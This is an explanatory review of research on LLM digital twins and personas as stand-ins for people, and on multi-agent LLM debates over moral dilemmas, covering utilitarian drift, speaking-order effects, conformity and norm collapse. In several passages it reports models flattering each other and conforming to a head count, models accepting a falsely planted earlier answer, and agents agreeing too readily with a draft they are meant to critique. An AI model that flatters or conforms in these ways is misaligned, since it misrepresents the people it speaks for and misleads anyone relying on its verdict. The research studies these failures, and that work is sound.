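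Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, fairness, politics and hiring by algorithm, and gave the twins the same questions. The main results come from GPT-4.1. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly.

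| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose that two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic agents might answer 3 for both, and twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

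The twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures. So the lack of variety that Wang and colleagues found in 2023 persists in newer models, even when they are given a great deal of personal information. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232.

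For a moral panel, the pattern of errors is more worrying than the averages, because a panel of a thousand twins could reach a consensus that the people they are modeled on don't share. The correlation was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and many moral questions are both. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also more willing than their human counterparts to accept hiring by algorithm and to pay taxes for universal healthcare.

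The two projects conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different things and counted matches differently. Park and colleagues tested general attitudes, which a long interview or survey is likely to touch on, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar tasks. Twins seem to work best on questions close to ones the person has already answered, but deliberation is most useful on questions people haven't yet considered.

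*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds personas from Dutch panel members' answers before 2023 and tests them on the same people's later answers. It separately checks individual answers, overall distributions and fairness between demographic groups, and finds such personas most useful for survey design. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) carries estimates over from one dataset to another, explicitly assuming that the twins' errors stay stable between the two. Checking that assumption for a new moral question requires asking some real people.

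Nearly all these tests offer a fixed list of answers. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that only four of 53 studies that simulate people with language models relied mainly on free text. They argue that fixed options hide minority views and opinions that researchers didn't anticipate. A person's simulated twin could choose the same option as she does every time but never raise the objection she would raise in a discussion.

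### Writing someone else's objections

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained agents to write a particular person's critique of a draft group statement, given the draft and that person's opinion. They used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group. The participants then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it.

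Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative doesn't need to copy a person's exact words. It needs to lead the group to an equally good outcome for the participants. They define the shortfall roughly as follows:

shortfall = max D(E[Q(ω)] with the real people, E[Q(ω)] with the agents)

Here ω is the outcome, Q gives its value to each participant, E is the average over possible outcomes, and D measures the difference between the two sets of values. The maximum is taken over every decision procedure and way of valuing outcomes under consideration, so an agent has to do well in the worst case.

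In one example, the draft supported a wealth tax, and a participant replied that a severe tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained agent (30 billion parameters) made the same point. The smaller one (1 billion) wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". An untrained version of the larger model questioned whether there should be a tax at all. An agent can therefore misrepresent a person by agreeing too readily or by inventing a disagreement.

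When trained agents replaced one participant or the whole group, the predicted approval of the final statement hardly fell, whereas untrained agents lowered it significantly. But a model predicted this approval, and nobody asked the participants whether they felt well represented. Each agent was also given an opinion that the person it represented had written on the question under discussion. All the agents were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model, and there seems to be no replication with a current model.

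The experiment also shows a problem with judging a representative by outcomes. A second model compared each final statement with the one that the real critiques had produced. By this measure, trained and untrained agents differed little when an agent replaced only one participant. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. If only the final statement counts, any agent can represent a person whom the mediator ignores, because nothing the agent writes will change the result. This matters in moral deliberation, where the lone objector may be right. The full definition guards against the problem by considering many procedures, but the experiment used only one.

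### Accuracy is not authority

Even if an agent could predict a woman's vote correctly every time, she could still object if someone counted its vote in place of hers. She might have wanted to abstain, to persuade the others, or to hear their arguments before deciding. An agent's accuracy also doesn't give her the power to choose it, complain to it or remove it, as voters can with elected politicians, even though politicians often misjudge what their voters think.

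Consent is easiest to arrange for digital twins. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), Joon Sung Park, who led the interview project, compares an agent to a person's genomic data and says that person should own and control the agent. According to Stanford HAI, researchers must apply for access, and participants can check a log of what their agents have been doing. These measures offer some protection, but agreeing to an interview isn't the same as agreeing to a particular vote by the agent, and participants can find a mistake in the log only after the agent has made it.

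The Twin-2K-500 data shows how hard it is to share data openly while giving participants control over their twins. Anyone can download the participants' answers and build twins of them, and Peng and colleagues report about 15,000 downloads. To protect privacy, the dataset leaves out the identifiers that would let outsiders contact participants. Outsiders who build a twin therefore can't ask the participant whether it is accurate, and the participant has no obvious way to learn that it exists.

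With a persona such as "a blind person", there is nobody to ask for consent. Wang and colleagues connect this to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have campaigned for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. If an agent playing an autistic person repeats what outsiders think, it could give the carers' view a second vote in the name of people who disagree with it.

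Playing people's own words avoids some of this. In the Agora experiment, Ravi and colleagues let students hear recordings of the interviewees whose support GPT-4.1 was predicting. The predictions matched the interviewees' earlier votes on the two original policies 82% of the time. But the model also chose the clips, and it was instructed to find passages that supported its prediction. If it misjudged someone's view of a new draft, hearing that person's real voice could make the mistake more convincing.

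Jarrett and colleagues say that their agents are for simulation and should not become "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". They want to use the agents to improve a decision procedure cheaply, then test it with real people. This limit is sensible because an agent that votes in a meeting needs someone's authority, unlike one that helps to design the meeting.

### When the alternative is silence

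Defenders of simulated voices can reply that many people affected by a decision will never take part in making it. Neither of Zohny's ethics panels had a member who spoke for patients waiting for a ventilator, and even an imperfect agent might have made the others consider them. Wang and colleagues also accept that simulation is easier to defend when it supplements real participants, or when taking part would distress them. The risk is that an imperfect agent makes a committee feel it has consulted people when it hasn't, whereas without the agent their absence would be easier to notice.

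The strength of the reply depends on why the person is absent. Most patients can talk, and a hospital that simulates them is usually saving time or money. It could use agents to prepare better questions, but it should still ask the patients. Patients with disabilities have particular reason to insist on being asked, given how models portrayed people with impaired vision.

When a patient is unconscious, doctors already ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A twin could help if the patient had agreed to it in advance, tried it out and corrected its answers. Relatives and doctors would then weigh its answers as evidence and remain responsible for the decision. Dementia is harder because the patient's wishes may have changed. In the invented case of Ines's father, a twin built from an interview ten years ago might answer that the promise never to move him into a home must be kept.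 If he now enjoys company and has forgotten the promise, the twin would represent his earlier wishes, and the family would still have to decide how much those wishes should count.

Future people can't speak for themselves, so the reply has more force. But nobody can interview or survey them before the decision takes effect to check whether the agent got their opinions right, and the decision may even affect what they come to value. An agent can still argue from interests they will almost certainly have, such as clean water and a stable climate. But to give it a vote, the designers would have to decide how many votes people who don't yet exist should get, which would settle a disputed moral question before the debate began.

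Animals can't consent or complain in words either, but researchers can observe what a hen avoids and how hard she will work to reach a nest. An agent that speaks in the first person as a hen would only add invention to this evidence. Wang and colleagues worried that much of what models learn about blind people comes from sighted writers, and everything models learn about hens comes from humans. An agent that speaks openly as an advocate and cites the studies would be easier to check. A human advocate could do the same job, and the committee could hold that person responsible for mistakes.

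## Groups of identical agents accept more harm for the greater good

Discussion changes agents' answers even when they share an underlying model and have no personas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) found that copies of a model judge killing one person to save others less harshly after a discussion than when they answer alone.

### Poison or a switch

In one dilemma, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop him. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life in the impersonal version. The outcomes are the same, so an act utilitarian should rate the two alike.

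Each of the six models first answered alone, giving a written argument and a score from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Two or three agents running the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming for consensus. After the discussion, each agent privately gave another written argument and score. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and there seems to be no replication with newer ones.

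In personal dilemmas, every model's scores rose. Keshmirian and colleagues estimate the shift in log-odds, which are hard to picture, so the last column illustrates it with a hypothetical dilemma that a model alone would score 5 or higher 20% of the time.

| Model | Estimated shift | Odds of a higher score multiply by | Chance of 5 or higher in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
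| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

Across all models, the shift in personal dilemmas was 0.74 for pairs and 0.55 for groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas it was −0.03 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or more. Group size can matter in other tasks too. NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which groups built from the same model reached opposite outcomes only because they differed in size.

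When the models answered alone, their average scores on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral score of 4. A group could therefore score somewhat higher and still disapprove.

### How human groups differ

Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had earlier run a similar experiment on people. According to Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), groups reached more utilitarian verdicts than people did individually. But the discussion didn't change the members' own judgments, and they went along with verdicts they didn't necessarily accept.

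The agents' private scores did change, so the agents resemble human groups less closely than they first appear to. These scores are also private in only a limited sense, because an agent's last prompt contains the whole discussion, including its own rising scores. A model that has just written several arguments for a score of 6 is likely to continue in the same direction.

The human participants also felt less stressed after deciding together, perhaps because they shared the responsibility. Nobody has shown a comparable effect in models, although their wording changed. A classifier labelled 39% of the solo arguments as disgusted, compared with 19% of the group arguments, while the share labelled neutral was 37% for solo arguments and 51% for group ones. But an agent in the sixth round is mostly replying to its partner, which leaves less room for describing the killing and may explain the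 difference.

### Three routes to the same score

An agent that becomes more willing to accept the poisoning may give more weight to the lives saved, give less weight to the rule against killing, or be more inclined to act in general. Keshmirian and colleagues used the CNI model to separate these explanations. This method from psychology is named after consequences, norms and inaction, and uses four kinds of dilemma.

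| Dilemma | Someone who cares only about outcomes | Someone who cares only about norms |
|---|---|---|
| Acting has the better outcome and respects the norm | Acts | Acts |
| Acting has the better outcome but breaks the norm | Acts | Doesn't act |
| Not acting has the better outcome and respects the norm | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |
| Not acting has the better outcome but breaks the norm | Doesn't act | Acts |

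The poisoning belongs in the second row, where all three changes make the agent more likely to act. Their effects in the other rows distinguish them. More concern for outcomes makes action more likely in the first two rows and less likely in the last two. Less concern for norms makes action more likely in the middle two rows and less likely in the first and last. A general readiness to act makes action more likely in all four.

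The models also took the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which has separate questions on impartial concern for everyone's welfare and willingness to harm some people to benefit others.

In human groups, the shift comes mainly from more concern for outcomes, but in models the cause varied. GPT-4.1 became more focused on outcomes and on impartial welfare, Llama 3.3 favoured the greatest overall good even when that broke norms, and Qwen3 and QwQ became readier to act when acting did the most good. Any of these changes can raise scores in personal dilemmas, because such dilemmas don't distinguish between them.

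The explanations for the shift are less certain than the shift itself. Gemma 3 had the largest shift in personal dilemmas, yet Keshmirian and colleagues describe it as utilitarian only when an action stays within moral norms, which poisoning a patient does not. An early version of the study also described GPT-4.1 differently, as a model that generally follows rules but makes exceptions when the benefits are large.

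### Changing the partner or the instructions

In follow-up experiments, pairs of agents on the same model again shifted towards accepting harm (+0.29), while pairs on different models shifted the other way (−0.30). The estimate for pairs that mixed larger and smaller models was +1.40. If the signs mean the same thing throughout, mixing sizes made the shift much bigger. However, a summary of the study, Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, describes this result as a reversal. Until this discrepancy is resolved, designers shouldn't assume that every mixture of models will reduce the shift.

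The agents' instructions also affected their scores. When both agents were told to reason as deontologists, their scores rose by 0.377 between the first round and the joint judgment. When a deontologist was paired with a utilitarian, the scores fell by 0.323. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that mixing moral frameworks is a promising way to undo the shift.

Another possible explanation is that the agents gradually stop following their instructions and drift back to the model's usual score. Suppose a model normally gives a score of 3, but gives 2 as a deontologist and 6 as a utilitarian. Two deontologists would then start at 2 and drift up, while a mixed pair would start with an average of 4 and drift down. That fits both results without any general pull towards utilitarianism. Testing pairs of utilitarians would help to distinguish the explanations, because their scores should fall if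 agents drift back to the model's usual score. Under either explanation, the result is evidence against relying on a deontologist agent to keep to its theory, since these agents drifted even when their only partner agreed with them.

Keshmirian and colleagues also tested whether longer reflection alone could cause the shift, by having a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. According to Papernotes, this produced no significant shift. But the control differed from group deliberation in two ways, since the model had no partner and criticised its reasoning instead of seeking consensus.

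The discussion prompt asked the agents to reach a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. This request may be important, but none of the follow-up experiments was designed to test its effect. In a published example, two agents consider a parent in wartime who must hand over one child for deadly experiments or lose both. Their scores rose from 2 on the first turn to 5 on the fourth and 6 on the eighth, then stayed at 6 through the twelfth. In private they gave 7 and 6. In the early turns, the agents raise relevant points about coercion and saving one child. Later, they mostly praise each other's insight, repeat the phrase "moral resilience" and suggest that a higher score might be warranted. A 6 may be reasonable, since refusing would save nobody, but the last few turns add little reason for it.

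### Norm collapse in a mixed group

Groups of different models can also shift their verdicts. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds, speaking in random order because the order can affect the verdict. They were unanimous on 364 dilemmas in the first vote and on 947 by the end.

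Todorov and colleagues compared the votes with those of people in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about such cases. They estimated how much each of nine attributes affected the choice of whom to spare. A score of 1 for species would mean always sparing humans over animals, and 0 would mean species made no difference. The average gap between models and people was 0.209 for the first votes and 0.315 for the groups' final decisions.

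Moderate preferences turn into simple rules, such as always saving humans, in a pattern called norm collapse. The five models' average effect for species rose from 0.61, close to the human figure, to 0.97. The gaps for age and gender shrank instead.

The figures for obeying the law look odd because they imply that the groups strongly preferred to spare people crossing illegally, whereas in a published example the agents argue for sparing the law-abiding. If the sign is reversed, the average gaps become about 0.13 and 0.24, so the increase remains.

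A bigger problem is that the comparison sets five separate votes against one group decision, and combining votes makes preferences look more extreme even without discussion. If each of five agents independently spares humans 80% of the time, a majority will spare them 94% of the time. If the models' first votes on species varied independently, majority voting alone would give an effect of about 0.93, so debate would explain little of the rise to 0.97. A fair test of debate would compare the final decisions with the majority of the first votes.

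Debate did change individual agents' votes, though. Llama's effect for species rose from 0.14 to 0.95, and the odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for agents that began in the minority. In one dilemma, the car must hit either three children crossing on a red signal or three elderly people crossing on green. Only Qwen initially voted to spare the children, and it argued in the second round of statements that children are less responsible for what they do. Grok replied that "a strong consensus emerges in favor of A", the option that spared the elderly, and counted four of the five agents on that side. Qwen then changed its vote. Grok was treating agreement as an argument, but it and the other agents had also given reasons, so the example doesn't show that the head count persuaded Qwen.

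The two studies' results on impersonal harm seem to conflict. Keshmirian and colleagues found no shift in impersonal dilemmas, and their mixed-model pairs became less willing to accept harm. The car dilemmas are also impersonal, yet the five models' average effect for saving more lives rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The difference may come from the models' starting positions. Five different models often begin divided, so they can agree only if a minority changes its position. Copies of one model usually begin closer together, so a shift among them needs some other cause.

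### Better judgment, conformity or format

Neither experiment shows that groups make worse moral judgments. A utilitarian could welcome higher scores in personal dilemmas because the agents are giving less weight to whether the doctor uses poison or a switch, while a Kantian could see the same change as a growing tolerance for using people as means. Calling the shift an error requires a moral premise that the scores don't provide. Todorov and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the group decisions were morally worse. People's answers in the Moral Machine aren't a moral standard either, and those people hadn't deliberated.

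Researchers can study what caused the shift without settling which moral theory is right. If good arguments caused it, a fresh agent that reads only the arguments, without the scores or any sign of how many agents agreed, should shift about as much. Utilitarian and deontologist readers could also mark which arguments were new and relevant, whether or not they agreed with the verdict.

To test for conformity, researchers could show an agent the scores without the arguments. They could also script a partner that always gives low scores and repeats one weak reason. If the agent lowers its scores to match this partner as readily as it raises them to match others, the shift has more to do with conformity than with utilitarianism.

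Researchers need to test the effect of the discussion format itself. One test is a sealed monologue, in which an agent writes as many turns as it would in a discussion but sees only its own earlier ones. If the scores still rise, the other agents aren't needed to explain the increase. Researchers could also run the discussions without asking for consensus.

Another possibility is that agents which keep adding qualifications drift towards the middle of the scale. Since the solo averages were below the midpoint of 4, this would look like a utilitarian shift. It can't explain the wartime example, where the scores went well past the middle, but it might explain part of the average shift. Researchers could test this with dilemmas that agents score above 4 when alone, because drift towards the middle should lower those scores and a utilitarian shift should raise them.

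## How speaking order and turn-taking change a shared moral verdict

Keshmirian and colleagues found a shift towards utilitarian answers, whereas speaking order can push a verdict in any direction, depending on which agent goes first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) varied the turn-taking in more than 30,000 debates about quarrels from Reddit, while keeping the quarrels and the models the same. Their paper, *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, was revised in 2026 as *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*.

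Most of the debates were among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged 1,000 quarrels by choosing one of five verdicts about who was to blame. In a simultaneous debate, the agents give their first verdicts before reading one another's. In a sequential debate, the second agent reads the first agent's answer before giving its own verdict.

### Answering at the same time

In simultaneous debates between two models, GPT hardly ever changed its verdict.

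| Pair | Agreed at once | Still disagreed after four rounds | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 66.1% | 9.4% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

The last column understates the contrast because it includes dilemmas where the agents agreed from the start and had nothing to revise. When Claude and GPT initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT about 9%. Gemini and GPT initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas, and GPT changed its verdict on six of them.

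GPT's views dominated the debates. In the first round, it blamed only the other party, not the poster, in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini did so in a little over half. After the debates, the agreed verdicts were distributed much like GPT's first-round verdicts. Claude's most common change was from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party. Gemini often switched from blaming the poster to blaming the other party.

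### Answering in turn

When GPT answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. So in roughly a quarter of the dilemmas, GPT seems to have adopted Claude's verdict instead of the one it would have given alone. Gemini also agreed in the first round about 90% of the time when it answered after either Claude or GPT.

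Claude, by contrast, agreed with GPT in the first round only about 40% of the time when GPT spoke first, less often than when Claude had not read GPT's answer. Perhaps speaking second prompted Claude to offer a different view.

Suppose that, judging alone, GPT would blame only the other party and Claude would blame both parties. In a simultaneous debate, Claude will probably switch to GPT's verdict, but if Claude speaks first, GPT will probably switch to Claude's. A designer who knows this can often choose the verdict by choosing the protocol, even with the same dilemma and models.

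Agreement in the first round is also weaker evidence in a sequential debate. Agents that answer separately have each judged the case, whereas the second agent in a sequential debate may have done little more than endorse the first, and the debate then ends before anyone has objected. The 90% therefore reflects fewer independent judgments than the 66%.

When three agents spoke in turn, nearly every debate ended in agreement. When GPT went first and Claude third, more than 70% of the debates ended with the agents blaming only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude went second, possibly because Gemini then read a second opinion before answering.

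The first speaker's verdict doesn't always prevail, though. In one debate, a man did not want to spend his savings on a trip to Disney in Florida, and his girlfriend called that a dealbreaker. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude blamed neither of them, and GPT began, "I agree with Agent 2" (Claude). Gemini repeated its verdict in the second round, blamed both people in the third and neither in the fourth. In simultaneous debates, GPT had blamed neither side in only 5% to 8% of its first answers, so it may have been following Claude here, although it might also have reached that verdict alone.

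### Inertia and conformity

To separate an agent's loyalty to its own last verdict from its tendency to follow others, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates. For each agent m and dilemma d, it gives every possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ_mv + φ_dv + α_m × [v was m's last verdict] + γ_prev,m × n_prev(v) + γ_within,m × n_within(v)

Here θ is the agent's usual preference for the verdict, and φ is how strongly the dilemma favours it. The square bracket equals 1 if the agent gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 if it didn't, so α measures inertia. The two n terms count how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds and so far in the current one, and the γ terms measure conformity to each count. The probability of a verdict is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all five verdicts.

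The coefficients are easier to read as multipliers on the odds of a verdict. The multipliers in the DeepSeek row come from a separate set of debates.

| Model | Verdict was its own last one | Each appearance in an earlier round | Each appearance in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
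| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

If GPT, speaking first, would blame neither side in a dilemma 10% of the time, its odds of giving that verdict are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. If the agent before it has blamed neither side, the odds become 0.11 × 9.20 = 1.02, which is a probability of 1.02 / 2.02, or 51%. Two such agents would raise the probability to 90%. One such agent would raise Gemini from 10% to 37% and leave Claude at about 10%.

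These figures depend somewhat on the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed each debate to have its own leaning towards some verdicts, GPT's multiplier for the current round fell from about 9 to about 6, which would lower the 51% figure to about 41%. GPT still conformed most and Claude least.

GPT may show both inertia and conformity because it is easy to sway before it has given a verdict and hard to sway afterwards. Many sequential debates ended in the first round, where the second speaker read the first speaker's answer before giving any verdict of its own. That hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because GPT also revised its verdicts more often in sequential debates than in simultaneous ones, especially when it spoke right after Claude. Designers could test it by having the second speaker record a private verdict before reading the first speaker's answer.

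### Shared verdicts and shared values

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT's explanations appealed more to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication. Claude's favoured constructive dialogue, reconciliation and emotional intelligence, and Gemini's also leaned towards empathy. When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts, they often adopted GPT's values about personal liberty. GPT rarely changed its verdict in debates with Claude, but when it did, it most often adopted "empathy and understanding".

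The similarity score for two explanations was the number of values in both divided by the number in either. Two lists of five values with three in common would score 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Pair | Later agreed: first round → last round | Never agreed: first round → last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.23 → 0.27 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

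The agents' values converged when their verdicts did, but this doesn't show that one agent persuaded the other to care about different things. Agents that reach the same verdict tend to cite similar values anyway. Across all the rounds in which GPT and Claude agreed, the similarity between the values in their explanations averaged 0.48, and in most of those rounds the agents had not yet read each other. An agent that switched verdicts for any reason, including conformity, would probably then write an explanation that suits the new verdict.

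The labels are also imprecise. One of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, and the overlap with Gemini's labels for the same text averaged 0.53, not much higher than the 0.48 for two different agents that agree.

### Changing the instructions

The original prompt instructed the agents to prioritize the correct verdict over consensus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen removed this instruction, but that had no effect on how often the agents changed their verdicts. The researchers then tried a "balanced" version, which gave agreement and correctness equal importance, and an "adversarial" one, which made convincing the opponent each agent's priority.

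| Simultaneous debates without agreement | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |

Under the balanced goal, every model changed its verdict more often. GPT's rate rose most, although GPT remained the least flexible model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's figures show disagreement falling in both pairs that included GPT, by more than half in one, although they write that consensus did not rise. Under the adversarial goal, the agents revised their verdicts less and disagreed more.

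Another prompt asked the agents to emphasise empathy and understanding. In debates with Claude, the share of GPT's messages that cited this value rose from 26% to 49%, while Claude's rose from 30% to 40%. Debate length and revision rates hardly changed. The clearest change was in the panel's vocabulary, which a designer who reads only the transcripts might mistake for greater compassion.

Instructions can also alter a verdict before any discussion begins. Gemini blamed only the other party about 27% of the time when it judged the dilemmas alone, but more than half the time when it had the debate instructions and hadn't yet read any other agent's answer. The two prompts also asked for different formats and lengths, so the prospect of a debate may not be the cause. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that, on 100 dilemmas, moving the instructions from the user's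 message to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, compared with about 4% when the model answered the same prompt again.

### Open models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran another 15,000 debates with open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed only the other party in 91% of its first answers and, like GPT, rarely changed its verdict. Unlike GPT, it didn't follow earlier speakers, and was less likely to give a verdict that had already come up in the current round (0.50 in the table of multipliers). Designers therefore can't assume that a model that rarely changes its verdict in simultaneous debates will follow earlier speakers in sequential ones.

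Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, changed its verdict in up to 45% of simultaneous debates, more than any other model. Yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70B version. It often kept changing its verdict without settling on its opponent's. A high revision rate can therefore indicate instability as well as openness to argument.

### Would newer models do the same?

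The three main models date from early 2025, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Each debate ran only once, so any one of them might end differently on a second run, but the averages over 1,000 dilemmas are probably reliable.

Related experiments suggest that inertia has weakened. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models 78 moral dilemmas and falsely told each model that it had previously chosen an answer other than its preferred one. GPT-4o then favoured the planted answer over its real one 90% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max and 12% for GPT-5.4.

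Resistance to other agents has not improved as clearly. In another of their experiments, an agent gave its verdict and then read arguments from three copies of the same model. GPT-5.4 held its position when two copies opposed it and one agreed. When all three opposed it, the probability it gave to its first answer fell by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.15 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4-mini instead became more confident in its first answer. Because the agents had already answered, the experiment can't show how a newer model behaves when it speaks second and has no verdict yet.

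Speaking order still matters when questions have a correct answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one stronger model on a panel with two copies of a weaker one. When the two sides had given different answers alone and the debate ended with one of those answers, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%, so the order effect was partly a source of error here. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable recovered almost half of its lost influence. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) also reports that the agent that opens a debate wins more often than chance, whichever side it argues.

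An earlier choice can influence later agents even when it comes without reasons. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended songs one after another and saw only how many recommendations each song already had. When the songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' appeal to agents that saw no counts did. This held for all 13 models. Models built to reason at length, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally followed the crowd less. Choosing songs is very different from assigning blame, but the result makes it harder to assume that GPT followed Claude only because Claude argued well.

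### Choosing an order

Motger and colleagues note that simultaneous turns reduce bias from ordering. They also describe hybrid designs, in which agents answer independently before they respond in turn. But simultaneous turns also favored GPT, the model least likely to revise its verdict. With three or more agents, the program must still paste the replies into each prompt in some order, and Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which replies placed later had more influence.

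Some designers randomise the speaking order, as Todorov and colleagues did for their car dilemmas. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six agents speak in a new random order each round. This prevents a designer from favouring one agent across many cases, but the verdict in a single case may still depend on the order drawn.

Speaking order may have a different effect on a panel whose agents are assigned moral views, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen's agents were not. An agent instructed to reason as a Kantian should be harder to sway, at least if it follows its instructions. But if every persona runs on a model that conforms as readily as GPT-4.1, the first speaker's theory could gain more influence than its arguments justify. Three agents can speak in only six orders, so designers could run each order several times and report how often each verdict wins under it.

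## How facts and disagreement disappear as agents talk

Randomising the speaking order removes one source of bias, but agents that share an underlying model can still drift towards that model's default position. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, given only the persona "You are an American", showed the model's default ratings when it was assigned no party. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the transcript and averaged them over 40 debates per topic.

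The third agent hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On three topics it leaned towards the Democrat, so the Republican moved the most. On illegal immigration it had no clear lean, and both partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans drifted the same way in debates without the third agent. Two Republican agents talking only to each other also became more moderate, whereas an experiment with real Labour and Conservative supporters in England found that like-minded groups became more polarised.

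To test whether the model's opinion was the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican, then reran the debates with the original personas. All the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards Republican views. This is strong evidence that the model's opinion was the cause, because the personas and topics stayed the same. But the models (GPT-3.5, Mistral and Solar) all date from 2023, and the agents rated their own attitudes. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommends using a separate judge instead.

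### How a slight lean can take over

A model's lean doesn't have to be strong to dominate a group. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts an equation that physicists use for magnets:

next m = tanh((J × m + h) / T)

Here m is the group's average position, from −1 if every agent says no to +1 if every agent says yes. The term h is the model's own lean, J is how strongly agents follow one another, and T is how random their answers are. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

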